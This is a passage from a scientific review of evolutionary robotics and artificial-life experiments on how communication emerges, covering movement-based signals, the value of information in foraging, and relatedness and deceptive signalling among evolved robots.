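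By generation 110, a new type of robot had evolved that reversed when its partner stayed close for long enough. The partner then had no obstacle in front of it, so it resumed driving forward and, in effect, followed. This worked only in mixed pairs, and two robots of the same type remained stuck. Both types persisted until about generation 370 and became better at their roles. Robots also began to circle, and later to turn on the spot, when they sensed nothing. This made them more likely to end up face to face, a position that had previously left them stuck but now allowed mixed pairs to move together.

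The final behaviour, in which identical robots can take either role, took another thousand generations to form. Each robot turns counterclockwise until it almost faces its partner. The first to finish moves up close and rocks back and forth. If the other robot senses this closeness while it is still turning, it reverses and becomes the leader. Quinn confirmed in the neural network that a robot reverses if the sensor in front of its left wheel stays at or near its maximum for three consecutive time steps, before one of the front sensors has detected anything.

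Driving forward and avoiding collisions were each useful on their own, and together they created situations in which reversing was useful too. Once robots reversed when a partner came close, a robot could make its partner reverse by moving close to it.

Arranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with different sensors, a somewhat different score and controllers made of if-then rules. They got much the same dance, so it does not depend on the details of Quinn's robots, but they doubted that it was communication. Suppose a friend who is picking you up drives around the block until you appear, and you go outside when you see the car pass. The two of you are coordinated, but your friend is circling only to check whether you are there. If you instead settle on three honks, the honking is a signal.

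Before calling the dance a signal, they wanted evidence that it had become exaggerated because of its effect on the partner. They tried to encourage exaggeration by adding noise to the sensors and giving agents one or two bits of memory. Noise lowered the scores and memory raised them. In some runs with memory, the rocking grew from one step each way to two, but these runs did not have the highest average scores, and there was no general trend. They concluded that the dance is "at best a borderline case of true signalling".

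That may be too strict for Quinn's original run. Maynard Smith and Harper's definition requires that an act evolved because of its effect on others, and exaggeration is only one sign of such a history. Moving up close seems to have spread because it made partners reverse, but Quinn did not run an ablation that would settle this, such as disabling the reversal and letting evolution continue. Arranz and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that these agents have very little to communicate about. The partner always starts within range, the world contains nothing else, and the goal never changes.

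### Timing before code

In an experiment by Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023), reported in *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, agents had a ready-made channel for communicating about food that the receiver could not see, but they evolved to communicate through their movements anyway.

A sender and a receiver start in a nest on a circular track with five feeding sites, one of which holds food. Only the sender can detect the food, and only while the sender is at that site. The sender can emit a signal of any strength from 0 to 1, which the receiver detects only when both are in the nest. Each trial lasts 100 time steps. The score is the share of the last 20 steps that the receiver spends at the food, averaged over five trials with the food at a different site each time. The program used this score to choose parents in tournaments of ten, in 40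 populations of 1,000 pairs, for 25,000 generations.

When Bernard and colleagues blocked the signal, receivers either went to the same site every time or toured all five, and scored about 0.2. With the signal, the average score was 0.47. The researchers expected senders to vary the strength of the signal according to where the food was, but the strength hardly varied. Scores barely changed when they replaced it with an average that carried no information about the food. However, shifting when the signal began lowered scores in 38 of the 40 populations. Making senders stay in the nest once they arrived removed the information in the signal's duration and lowered scores in 21 populations.

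Bernard and colleagues propose that senders returned sooner when the food was close to the nest, so their arrival time was at first a cue to the food's location. The runs fit this explanation, since on average a population's score first rose clearly above 0.2 only 1.4 generations after its senders' timing began to vary with that location.

The experimenters then made senders move at a fixed speed in one direction, which removed the timing cue. All 40 populations evolved to use the strength of the signal and reached a higher average score of 0.51. Some of the gain may come from the fixed route, since these senders no longer had to evolve a way to find the food and get back. But the populations needed 42 times as many generations to rise above 0.2. Signal strength has to vary with the food's location by chance before receivers can gain by responding to it.

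None of the populations that communicated by timing switched to the better code. If either the sender or the receiver changes its code alone, the receiver goes to the wrong place. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) had already found that an established code can hinder the evolution of more efficient ones, and that unrelated robots can evolve to deceive each other.

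Bernard and colleagues describe the change from cue to signal as ritualization. An animal's cue usually comes from behaviour that already benefits it. In this simulation, the score counts only the receiver's time at the food, so a sender gains from finding food or returning early only through what the receiver then does. The first informative arrival times were therefore accidents of randomly wired networks. As soon as receivers responded to them, selection could favour a sender's timing, but only because of that response. By Maynard Smith and Harper's definition, the cue could then become a signal almost at once.

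### Signals and movement shape each other

Movement also matters when agents use a separate channel for signals. Marocco and Nolfi (2007), in *Emergence of Communication in Embodied Agents*, evolved teams of four identical robots to split between two target areas. At each time step, a team earned 0.25 points for every robot in an area and lost 1 point for every robot beyond two in the same area. Each robot could emit a number between 0 and 1, which other robots detected up to a metre away. The score did not reward signalling directly, but teams that evolved with signals outscored teams that evolved without them.

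In the best runs, a robot alone in a target area emitted a signal that attracted others, while two robots in the same area emitted a fluctuating signal that kept others out. Among robots with some memory, a third robot entered an area that already held two in 2.3% of trials, compared with 82.6% when the experimenters disabled hearing.

Robots approaching an area with one robot in it also evolved to go almost silent. When the experimenters prevented this, both robots reached the area in only 24% of trials, down from 97%. This is probably because a robot in the area switches to the repelling signal when it hears another robot nearby.

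These signals could be useful only if robots already entered target areas and stayed there. The signals then affected which movements raised a robot's score. Robots with memory evolved to search in wide curves and found the areas quickly, while robots without memory moved in tighter curves and took longer. The faster searchers scored higher when signals kept surplus robots out of an area, but they scored no better with hearing disabled because they crowded into the same area more often.

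Marocco and Nolfi infer that better signalling made faster searching worthwhile, and that being worse at avoiding full areas kept robots without memory from evolving to search faster. This inference is plausible, but it rests largely on comparing two kinds of robot at the end of evolution, so it does not establish which ability appeared first.

### Borrowing a signal that already works

Cope and McBurney tested a cooperative form of sensory manipulation, in which agents can imitate a useful signal that their environment already produces. Two agents on a small grid earn 10 points each time both stand on a resource, and lose 0.1 points on each step when they don't. The resource sometimes emits a signal, and agents near enough can sense its direction. Moving toward that signal is useful even if the other agent never signals. If agents can emit the same signal, one that has found the resource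 can summon its partner, which has already evolved to move toward the signal.

In one mathematical model, a useful signal requires the right mutations in both the speaker and the listener at the same time if the listener responds at random. If the listener already responds correctly, only the speaker has to mutate. When a large enough mutation has a 1% chance of occurring and the listener has four possible actions, the two mutations together are at least 400 times less likely than the speaker's alone.

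The evolutionary results are weaker. Cope and McBurney ran ten populations that could imitate the resource and ten that could not. Seven failed in each group, so imitation did not make success more common. These failures are another case of signals not taking hold although they would have helped. Among the six populations that succeeded, the three that could imitate performed better than the three that could not, but this is too few populations to be strong evidence.

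They also trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a network adjusts to the rewards it receives instead of competing to leave offspring. This time the grid was larger and the resource had five signals. Agents that could emit only those five signals began to improve earliest, but their final average reward was 8.5. Agents that shared just one signal with the resource reached 11.9. Agents that could not imitate at all averaged 9.8, but their results varied so widely that this average is unreliable.

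In the runs with one shared signal, agents used it more often as their rewards began to rise and less often once the rewards levelled off. A signal that imitates the resource gives a listener a reason to respond, but the imitation later becomes a handicap because the listener can't tell whether it has heard the resource or its partner.

### Finding a mate

Agents that must find each other to breed can gain from signalling even when the simulation gives them no score. Werner and Dyer built an early simulation of this kind in *Evolution of Communication in Artificial Organisms* (1992). Immobile females could see the nearest male within a five-by-five block of cells and send a three-bit signal to the males there. The males were blind but could hear and move. A female whose signals guided males to her bred more often. Marocco and Nolfi write that the females evolved a few signals that worked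 like "go forward", "turn left" and "turn right". According to the abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, subspecies with different dialects also evolved and competed.

Signalling was almost bound to evolve in this world, because without it a blind male could find a female only by chance. Werner and Dyer started with random neural networks, so females probably emitted various signals, and males reacted to them in various ways, from the beginning. Selection could then favour the signals and responses that happened to help males find females. Such a population starts between the corners of the payoff table, with some agents already calling and some already responding.

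*On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* simulates agents on an island in a world called NoiseWorld. Each agent senses its own position but cannot detect any other agent. It emits a single number and receives the number its nearest neighbour emits, but not that neighbour's direction or distance. Its controller is a set of equations that evolves through mutation and recombination. When two agents come close enough, they automatically have a child. The program then puts the parents and child in new random places and kills an agent at random to keep the population constant.

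Selection in NoiseWorld is nearly the reverse of survival-only selection. Deaths are random, with exceptions such as agents that wander off the edge of an island, and behaviour mainly affects how often an agent meets a partner.

At first, agents met only by accident. On one island, signalling began after about 5 million time steps. By 31 million steps, an agent there emitted a number equal to 4.36 times its latitude, so a neighbour emitting a larger number was farther north. Signals that tracked position evolved in 99 of 100 runs. In the 90 runs where signalling developed no further, the busiest island averaged about 20,000 births per 100,000 steps, compared with 7,600 in runs without communication.

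NoiseWorld has a dedicated channel, so Quinn's objection applies to it. Signals still evolved very reliably, probably for two reasons. Emitting a number carries no penalty, so selection does not remove agents whose signals no other agent uses. The equations can also include the agent's own coordinates, so its output may depend on its position by chance. Other agents would then have information to respond to before any signal had evolved.

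In nine runs, agents evolved a two-way code that conveys both latitude and longitude through a single number. An agent's output depends on its coordinates and on the number it receives. In the example the paper analyses, the more northerly agent at first emits the larger number. The agent with the larger number moves south and the other moves north. As their latitudes converge, both signals grow, but the western agent's grows faster and pushes the other's back down. From then on, the larger number identifies the western agent, and the two can close the remaining east-west gap.

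One signal in this exchange is not enough to locate an agent. A small number could come from an agent to the north, south or east of its partner, and the two signals must be considered together to tell which. This is why *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* calls the code symbolic. In the nine runs where this code evolved, the busiest island averaged about 23,900 births per 100,000 steps, roughly a fifth more than in runs with simple position signals.

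Whether the dialogue is symbolic is debatable. *A Signal-Centric Perspective on the Evolution of Symbolic Communication* (Lotito, Custode and Iacca, 2021) defines a symbol as an agreed representation of a concept, with exactly one symbol for each concept. The simple latitude code comes closer to that definition than the dialogue does. The NoiseWorld paper also describes the dialogue more plainly, as a feedback controller that brings two agents to the same point.

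Both agents gain a child when they meet, so neither benefits from misleading the other. The paper describes its world as free of conflicts of interest and leaves deception to later work. Some competition remains, however, because a third agent can overhear one side of an exchange and might reach a mate first if that side gave away the position. The paper suggests that eavesdropping may have favoured the two-way code but does not test this.

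## When information is worth sharing

Agents that are able to evolve a signal may still gain nothing from it. A receiver benefits only if the signal tells it something useful that it could not cheaply learn alone, and only if acting on the signal is worth more than the crowding or danger it brings. For a food call, the condition is roughly:

(b − a) × V > c + k

Here a is the chance that the receiver finds food by searching alone, b is its chance if it follows the call, and V is the value of the food. The receiver loses c by attending to the call and travelling to it, and k by sharing the food or meeting a predator there. Suppose V is 1, c + k is 0.2, and following a call raises the chance of finding food from 0.1 to 0.5. The receiver does better to follow the call, because the gain of 0.4 is more than the loss of 0.2. If the receiver's senses improve so that its chance of finding food alone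 rises to 0.4, the same call adds only 0.1, and the receiver does better to ignore it.

Calling must also benefit the sender, or it will not spread even where listening helps the receiver. In several of the experiments below, sender and receiver are clones with a shared score, so whatever helps one helps the other. In others, the sender cannot eat without a partner.

### Two robots and a compass

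Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, varied how much a receiver could learn on its own. The agents were two simulated e-pucks, which are small two-wheeled robots. In each episode, the program put the robots and a circle of food, 10 cm in radius, in random places on a square floor one metre wide. A robot could detect the food only by driving over it. It could also emit a one-bit signal with no built-in meaning at any moment, and its partner sensed the signal's strength and direction at any distance.

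The two robots were clones, and the program selected them as a team. Their score was the share of a 60-second episode that each spent on the food, averaged over both robots and six episodes. Signaling neither earned nor lost points. Each run evolved 48 genomes for 150 generations. Montes-Gonzalez then tested the best controller from each run in 100 new episodes and repeated those episodes twice, once with the signal off and once with it arriving from a random direction.

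In one run, the robots also had a compass that gave the direction and closeness of the food. Six other runs had no compass, and three of those used a larger, 1.5-metre-wide arena and 90-second episodes.

| Condition | Strategy | Normal score | Signal off | Random direction | Steps with signal (on food / off food) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass, small arena | No signal | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0% / 0% |
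| No compass, small arena | Food signal | 0.588 | 0.460 | 0.353 | 96% / 1% |
| No compass, small arena | No signal | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.566 | 0% / 0% |
| No compass, small arena | Beacon | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.203 | 83% / 100% |
| No compass, large arena | Food signal | 0.551 | 0.378 | 0.328 | 99% / 3% |
| No compass, large arena | No signal | 0.387 | 0.389 | 0.387 | 0% / 0% |
| No compass, large arena | Beacon | 0.229 | 0.082 | 0.029 | 78% / 98% |

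With the compass, the robots drove almost straight to the food, arriving in 4.3 seconds on average (a score of 0.928). At top speed they could cover 54 cm in that time, and every robot started at least 30 cm from the food, so a signal could hardly have made them faster. Signalling fell below 1.5% of steps by generation 65 and to zero by generation 90.

The agents' silence with a compass is weaker evidence than their score. Montes-Gonzalez ran the compass condition only once, and two of the six runs without a compass also ended in silence. A useless signal that carries no penalty should drift, as the signals did in Reggia and colleagues' world without food or predators. The signal in the compass run may have disappeared by chance in a small population, or because incoming signals disturbed the partner's network.

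Without the compass, the three runs in the small arena reached almost the same score in different ways. In one, robots signalled when they were on the food and almost never elsewhere. In another, they never signalled, and each searched alone. In the third, they signalled nearly all the time away from food and intermittently while on it, so the signal showed each robot where its partner was.

The food signal was clearly in use, since switching it off lowered the score by 0.128. But robots with the signal scored only 0.014 more than robots that had evolved without one. The signalling robots had come to depend on the signal and searched less well when it was missing. Measured against silent rivals, the signal was worth almost nothing in the small arena. (The beacon's collapse to 0.103 is harder to interpret, because a network that has evolved with a nearly constant input may fail without it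 for reasons unrelated to information.)

In the large arena, where food covered 1.4% of the floor instead of 3.1%, robots with a food signal now spent about 15 seconds more of each episode on the food than robots that searched alone. Robots with a beacon did worse than the solitary searchers. A beacon leads one robot to the other even if the other has found nothing, and two robots that stay together search less of the floor. Montes-Gonzalez also moved the controllers evolved in the small arena into the large one. The food signallers again did best, losing 5% of their score. The beacon users lost 23% and the solitary searchers 36%, which put the beacon users ahead of the solitary searchers. The beacon users' last place among the robots evolved in the large arena may therefore be particular to that run.

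Montes-Gonzalez concludes that communication emerges in proportion to the value of the information it transmits. The runs support a narrower claim, that a food signal is worth more when food is harder to find. They do not show that signalling evolves more often when food is harder to find, since some form of it appeared in two of three runs in each arena. Three runs per condition are too few to tell, because two successes in three are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 99% (95% confidence interval).

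A receiver must also be able to act on what it learns. In further runs, Montes-Gonzalez added built-in reflexes for exploring and avoiding obstacles. A model of the basal ganglia, brain structures that choose between competing actions, controlled when the reflexes took over from the network. In one such run, robots signalled on 97% of their steps on food and 16% of their steps elsewhere, so the signal carried information about food. Yet the team scored 0.257 with the signal and 0.268 without it. The reflexes took control on about a third of all steps, mostly away from the food, and interrupted robots that were searching for food or approaching it. When the reflexes' priorities could also evolve, obstacle avoidance weakened in all three runs, but the robots made use of a signal in only one.

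A much larger set of simulations gives similar results for cues. *Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents* reports 20,000 runs in which foragers received different combinations of inputs, and counts how often evolution reached a set foraging score. Agents that sensed the position of the nearest item succeeded most often. Adding the position and brightness of another agent's energy beacon made success less common, and agents with only the social inputs hardly ever succeeded. About 10% of the successful runs with direct sensing succeeded in the first generation, before any selection, because connecting the item's position to movement was enough. The beacon was also a poor guide, since it showed how well fed an agent was, not where food remained. The study therefore shows that agents ignore social information when they have something better, but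 does not establish when they would use it.

### Food that is neither too rare nor too common

A compass makes signals redundant by improving the receiver's senses. Abundant food can also make them redundant, since the receiver then succeeds without help. When food is very scarce, senders seldom have anything to report.

Chrupała (2026), in *The rise and evolution of a referential code*, mapped both limits in simulated colonies of bee-like agents. Honeybees that have found food dance in the nest, and the direction of the dance shows other workers where to fly. Each simulated colony inherits how precisely its workers point, how often they follow a dance, how readily successful workers dance, and how far they fly. At first, workers dance readily, but their dances are imprecise and other workers seldom follow them.

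Each of 60 colonies had 80 workers and made 12 foraging attempts in each of 50 episodes. The program chose parent colonies with probability proportional to their average payoff, so this was group selection on a foraging score. It deducted 1% of the value of one food load for following a dance and up to 2% for dancing, depending on precision. It deducted 2% for flying to the nearest possible patch and 16% for flying to the farthest.

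Chrupała varied the average number of food patches from 1 to 24 and their median radius from 15 to 600 metres. This gave 54 combinations, each with 50 runs of 60 generations. Precise pointing evolved only in a diagonal band of these combinations, where patches could be smaller if there were more of them. Pointing never evolved when the median radius was below a few tens of metres, however many patches there were. Where patches were both large and numerous, workers found food without help.

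Some geometry shows why. Even the most precise dance leaves a follower's heading with an error of about 20 degrees, once the noise in dancing and in reading the dance is included. Take a patch 4 km away and assume that every flight is long enough to reach it:

| Patch radius | Chance of hitting it in a random direction | Chance when following a precise dance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.7 percentage points |
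| 600 m | 4.8% | 33% | 28 percentage points |

The dance makes success about seven times as likely in both cases. For the small patch, though, the gain is only 0.7% of a food load, and following the dance uses up 1%, so a worker does better to ignore the dance even when it is completely honest and as precise as possible. For the large patch, the gain is many times what following uses up. But if there are 24 patches of that size, roughly 70% of random directions cross at least one, so a dance adds much less.

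Dances about tiny patches would also be rare, because 12 random flights find a single 15-metre patch at that distance in fewer than 2% of episodes.

Earlier models of bee foraging had found a similar pattern without simulating evolution. According to Chrupała, Beekman and Lew reported in 2008 that dancing can even lower a colony's food intake when patches are large and close to the nest. The same work also found that dances can direct workers to better patches, a benefit missing from Chrupała's model because its patches do not differ in quality. Real dances may therefore remain useful where food is abundant.

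A code can also change when the information it carries changes. Some honeybees build vertical combs, where a dancer cannot point straight at the food, so they dance at an angle to gravity that matches the angle between the food and the sun. Chrupała gave simulated colonies a growing bonus for tilting their combs, which made direct pointing less informative and the gravity code more informative. Under the most favourable settings that a computer search found, 90 to 95 of 100 new runs ended with a mostly vertical comb and the gravity code. Bernard and colleagues' populations never switched to a better code, but Chrupała's workers could blend the two codes in any proportion, so colonies could change in small steps that kept dancers and followers roughly in agreement. The favourable settings included a large bonus and large mutations, which Chrupała does not consider especially realistic.

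Whether signalling helps depends on how food is arranged as well as how much there is. In *The Limited Utility of Communication in Simple Organisms*, Scheutz and Schermerhorn compared foragers that followed fixed rules and did not evolve. Groups of two to five agents searched for 40 food items. When the items lay in one cluster, agents without signals collected 20.7 on average, and agents that approached signals from any distance collected 24.9. When the items were scattered, signalling agents collected slightly fewer than silent ones, 20.3 against 20.8. This is probably because an agent that finds a scattered item eats it before the others arrive, while in a cluster there is more food nearby.

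Messages that gave the exact location of the food did barely better than a simple signal, with 25.2 items in the clustered world. Almost all of the benefit disappeared when the signal reached only as far as agents could see food. These comparisons leave out any penalty for signalling, so they are biased in its favour.

Even competitors can gain from learning that the search is over. In *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026), two foragers can settle into a pattern where both explore, even though another pattern would be better for each of them or for the pair as a whole. Letting each agent change how much it explores when the other finds food often removed such patterns and raised the joint payoff by up to 20.9%. The signal is built into the model, so the results show how much the information is worth but not whether a signal would evolve.

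### Why an unrelated sender might call

Simulations that use clones or colonies don't have to explain what the sender gains. *Signalling and the Evolution of Cooperative Foraging in Dynamic Environments* (Torney, Berdahl and Couzin, 2011) simulated 512 agents whose food drifted in a turbulent flow, and its model did not rely on relatedness. Signallers called when they were in a rich patch, and all agents that were not already well placed tended to approach. The program chose parents by how much food they had encountered, minus a penalty for being a signaller.

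Signallers persisted when patches were of intermediate size and the flow was of intermediate speed. A signaller draws other agents close, including some signallers. When it later loses the moving patch, one of those signallers may still be in it and call. Signallers are more likely than silent agents to have other agents nearby, so they gain slightly more from each other's calls. This advantage required a few signallers at the start (the simulations began with eight) and faded as signallers became common, so they coexisted with silent agents. When patches were very small, agents found too little food to offset the charge for signalling, and signallers died out.

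Torney and colleagues do not model k directly. Their agents do not use up the food or get in each other's way, and a fixed penalty for signalling represents all such losses. If crowding increases with the number of agents that respond, this penalty will underestimate it where signals work best.

### Food that takes two

A sender has a more direct reason to call when it cannot eat alone. Wagner, in *Habitat, Communication and Cooperative Strategies*, put 100 agents in a grid where a food item was worth 100 points, split between the two or three agents present. An agent alone with food got nothing. An agent lost 10 points for each signal it sent, which reached agents up to two cells away. Points determined which agents became parents, so selection was again on a foraging score.

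With two agents sharing, a call has a net benefit for the caller if it raises the caller's chance of getting a partner by more than 10/50, or one in five. Wagner tested three levels of population density and three of food supply, with ten runs for each of the nine combinations. Signalling generally evolved except when density was high or food was scarce, though four of the nine combinations gave mixed results. In crowded worlds, agents found partners without calling. In one run with few agents and a moderate food supply, agents nearly always signalled when they were alone with food. Those that heard a signal always went toward it, unless they already had both food and company.

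In *Emerging communication and cooperation in evolving agent societies*, Buzing, Eiben and Schut (2005) varied how much agents need a partner. The agents live on a 50-by-50 grid, burn one unit of sugar per time step, and die when they run out or grow old. Sugar grows in piles. An agent can eat a pile alone if it is no larger than a set threshold, but larger piles require two or more agents, who share the sugar equally. An agent that finds a pile too large to eat alone may call, and others in the same row or column may take the call into account when they decide where to go. One gene sets the probability of calling and another sets the probability of listening. Both probabilities start at an average of 0.5, and calling uses no sugar.

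| Largest pile an agent can eat alone | Average calling gene | Average listening gene |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | slightly below 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 2 | rises above 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| 0 | population dies out | population dies out |

Each row summarises ten runs. When Buzing and colleagues disabled communication, populations survived only at a threshold of 4, where no agent needs a partner. With communication, they survived at every threshold except 0. Calling therefore became more common as conditions got harder, until populations could no longer survive.

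Listening spread earlier than calling, which surprised the experimenters. Listening may have spread first because a listener that learns of a large pile can go and eat, whereas a caller gains only if another agent hears the call and comes.

This world has no fitness function, but selection depends on more than survival. Two agents breed when they are next to each other, fertile and of opposite sexes. The child inherits both communication genes from the parent with more sugar, so having more sugar than a mate helps an agent pass on those genes. A call also brings potential mates to the caller. Calling could have spread through any of these advantages, and the experiment does not separate them.

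### Predators and unequal warnings

In the food experiments, a receiver that misses a signal can usually go on searching, but a missed warning may be fatal. In *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents*, Nunley (2026) evolved pairs of clones that had to reach the right kind of cover before a predator struck. Only one of the two kinds of cover was safe in each attack. Only one agent, chosen at random, received a warning that indicated the safe kind, and its partner could not find out alone.

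The score depended on the share of attacks that agents survived, with 90% of the weight on the worst of 20 trials. Selection on this survival score is stricter than survival-only selection because it ranks the survivors. Of more than 2,000 runs, 112 produced pairs that survived every attack. Blocking each agent in these pairs from hearing its partner cut the pairs' average score from 1 to about 0.58.

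That is strong evidence that the successful pairs needed the signal. We can infer little from it about how often such signals evolve, because Nunley analysed only the 5% of runs with perfect survival, and a pair can hardly achieve that if one member has to guess.

Some calls also benefited the caller. Agents could hear their own calls, and in about 20% of the perfect pairs, hearing the call kept the caller's escape going. When Nunley blocked only this self-hearing, those agents' score fell to 0.40, while agents that called after reaching safety still scored 0.90. Calling can therefore spread partly because it helps the caller, regardless of what others learn from it.

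Hesp, Heerebout and Phaf (2021), in *Evolutionary computation for bottom-up hypothesis generation on emotion and communication*, placed pairs of cloned agents in a simulation with food and predators. Each agent could emit a scent that its partner could smell from far away. A pair's fitness was the product of the two agents' energy levels and their lifetime, and if one died, the program removed both. The researchers expected the agents to evolve different signals for food and danger.

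After about 9,300 generations, pairs with the scent had an average fitness of 3,525, compared with 2,344 in a run without it. Disabling the scent lowered the average to about 2,300. But almost all of the gain came from four of the 36 pairs, which averaged 12,335. The other 32 averaged 2,424, barely more than pairs in the run without the scent.

The best pair did not use different signals for food and predators. An agent far from the stimulus behaved much the same whether its partner had met food or a predator, so the scent conveyed at most that something was there. The scent mainly let the agents find each other. They circled together, spiralling toward food and away from predators, and a predator had trouble homing in on either agent.

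Hesp and colleagues point out that agents in this world had little reason to distinguish food from danger at a distance. All the food lay in one corner and all the predators in another, and a pair that stayed together in a safe area could smell whatever came near. The scent was also each agent's only way of sensing its partner. Disabling it removed both the partner's presence and any message, so the test cannot show how much the message was worth. The difference between the results with and without the scent is also hard to generalise, because each condition had only one evolutionary run.

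### What a harder world changes

These results predict that food signals will be most common at intermediate difficulty, where agents often fail alone but succeed often enough to have something to report. Chrupała's diagonal band fits this prediction, as do the patch sizes that supported Torney and colleagues' signallers. The prediction also fits the decline in food calls that Reggia and colleagues saw when food sites became numerous and small.

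Buzing and colleagues found no such decline. In their world, calling increased until the population died out. The results probably differ because "harder" can mean different things. Raising the need for a partner leaves food as easy to find as before, so agents still have plenty to call about, and each call matters more. Making food scarcer raises the value of each report but reduces the number of reports. Wagner's world combines a need for partners with a varying food supply, and signalling failed there when food was scarce.

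The experiments also gave conflicting results on whether a more valuable signal is more likely to evolve. Buzing and colleagues' populations called more when the need was greater, but they began with agents that already called and listened half the time, using a code the designers had supplied. Montes-Gonzalez's robots had to evolve both the signal and the response. In the large arena, one of the three runs still ended in silence, scoring about 0.16 less than it would have with a food signal. Silence can be stable even when it lowers the score, so the value of information is a better predictor of whether a signal will last than of whether a population will find it.

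## Honest, deceptive and withheld signals under conflicting interests

A forager that calls others to food may get less of it. This loss hardly mattered when sender and receiver shared a score, as clones did in many of the experiments on the value of information, or when neither could eat alone. It matters when agents compete to reproduce, because giving a meal to a rival lowers the caller's score and raises the rival's. An agent may then do better by keeping quiet while still following other agents' calls. When Witkowski and Ikegami placed silent agents in a swarm, the agents did this and their descendants took over. An agent might also gain by sending rivals to the wrong place.

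### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping others can spread even if it harms the helper, provided that those it helps are likely enough to carry the same gene. The condition is now called Hamilton's rule:

rb > c

Here c is the fitness the helper loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, which is 0 for strangers, 0.5 for full siblings and 1 for clones.

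The rule follows from the Price equation. Suppose agents meet in pairs, and those with a calling gene raise their partner's fitness by b and lower their own by c. If a share p of the population carries the gene, a carrier's partner also carries it with probability r + (1 − r)p, while a non-carrier's partner carries it with probability (1 − r)p. These probabilities differ by r, so carriers gain rb more from their partners on average. Subtracting the c that carriers lose gives a difference in mean fitness of rb − c, and the gene spreads if this is positive.

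Suppose an agent finds more food than it can finish before the food rots. Alone, it would eat 10 units. If it calls, a neighbour that would otherwise have found 2 units comes and eats 8, and crowding reduces the caller's meal to 8. If each unit of food adds equally to fitness, the neighbour's benefit b is 6 and the caller's cost c is 2, so calling spreads when relatedness r is more than one third. Selection therefore favours calling to siblings, since 0.5 × 6 = 3 is more than 2, but not to cousins, whose relatedness is one eighth.

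Now suppose the patch holds only 10 units, which the caller could finish alone, and the neighbour takes 4 of them. The caller loses 4 and the neighbour gains at most 4. Calling can't spread even among clones, because it only moves food from one to the other.

### Food and poison that look alike

In 2007, Floreano and colleagues tested the effect of relatedness with simulated robots that could emit blue light. Colonies of ten robots searched a square arena three metres wide, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both sources gave off red light, so a robot could see them from anywhere but could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each. A robot gained a point for every 50-millisecond step on the food disc and lost one for every step on the poison disc. Each colony had ten trials of one minute.

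Emitting light had no direct effect on a robot's score. But it could lower the score by attracting other robots, since only eight could fit around the food and robots sometimes pushed each other away.

Each colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. Under individual selection, the program bred from the 200 highest-scoring robots in a population of 1,000. Under colony selection, it bred from all 200 robots in the best 20 of the 100 colonies. Both rules selected for foraging success. For each of the four combinations of relatedness and selection rule, the experimenters evolved 20 populations from random neural networks for 500 generations. They also evolved control populations with disabled lights.

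The table combines these results with the effect of the lights on performance, which *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009) gives as percentages. The last two columns cover populations that evolved to signal poison.

| Colony members | Level of selection | Effect of lights on performance | Time spent signalling when on poison | Populations that later switched to signalling food |
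|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colony | +14.1% | 82.3% | 0 |
| Clones | Individual | +16.7% | 18.3% | 3 |
| Strangers | Colony | +7.1% | 24.0% | 1 |
| Strangers | Individual | −4.7% | – | – |

Clones benefited from the lights under both levels of selection, as Hamilton's rule would suggest. When relatedness (r) is 1, a robot should signal whenever the others gain more in total than it loses.

Unrelated robots also evolved useful signals under colony selection, where a robot's chance of breeding depended on its colony's average score. Losing some food did not harm that chance if the others ate more as a result. The benefit was smaller than among clones, perhaps because the average score of ten different robots is a poor guide to the quality of any one genome. These colonies also performed worst when the lights were off.

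Two signalling codes evolved among cloned robots under colony selection. In 12 populations, robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven they also avoided blue light. Populations that signalled food scored 259.6 on average, compared with 197.0 for those that signalled poison. Floreano and colleagues suggest that signalling food works better because a feeding robot can keep signalling for as long as it eats, and its light remains visible when the crowd around the food hides the food's red light.

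None of the eight populations switched to the better code in the last 200 generations. As with Bernard and colleagues' timing codes, changing only the signal or only the response would have broken the communication. Four populations switched in the two conditions where robots seldom signalled poison, probably because abandoning a weak code does less damage.

Unrelated robots under individual selection, by contrast, tended to light up far from the food in all 20 populations, and their colonies did worse than colonies whose lights did not work. Floreano and colleagues describe this as deception. Mitri counts a signal as deceptive if it leaves receivers worse off than if they had not perceived it, as the robots' lights did on average. Mitri compares such signals to the false alarms of great tits, which scare other birds away from a crowded food source.

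In 17 of the 20 populations, robots still tended to approach such a light, although receivers should have evolved to ignore or avoid it. Floreano and colleagues tested this by placing a robot 50 cm from a stationary robot with its light on and checking whether the first robot had moved closer after ten time steps.

### How an accidental cue made deception possible

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) traced this attraction to a cue. They again evolved 20 populations of unrelated robots under individual selection. In one version, the program made every robot light up at random half of the time, wherever it was.

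Robots in this version could not choose to signal food, but their light soon became a cue to where it was, like the noise of chewing. The robots evolved to find food and stay near it, so after generation 2, blue light was more intense there than elsewhere. After generation 9, robots tended to approach the light.

In the other version, the use of the light could evolve. At first, robots lit up about half of the time everywhere, so the same cue appeared. Mitri and colleagues measured how well the direction of the light predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. It peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. By then, a robot that lit up at the food attracted competitors, and robots evolved to light up there less often. The information in the light fell steadily until generation 46, and after generation 52 robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

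This order of events explains how deception could arise. A light far from the food can mislead only robots that already approach lights, and they had evolved to do so when brightness was an accidental but honest sign of food.

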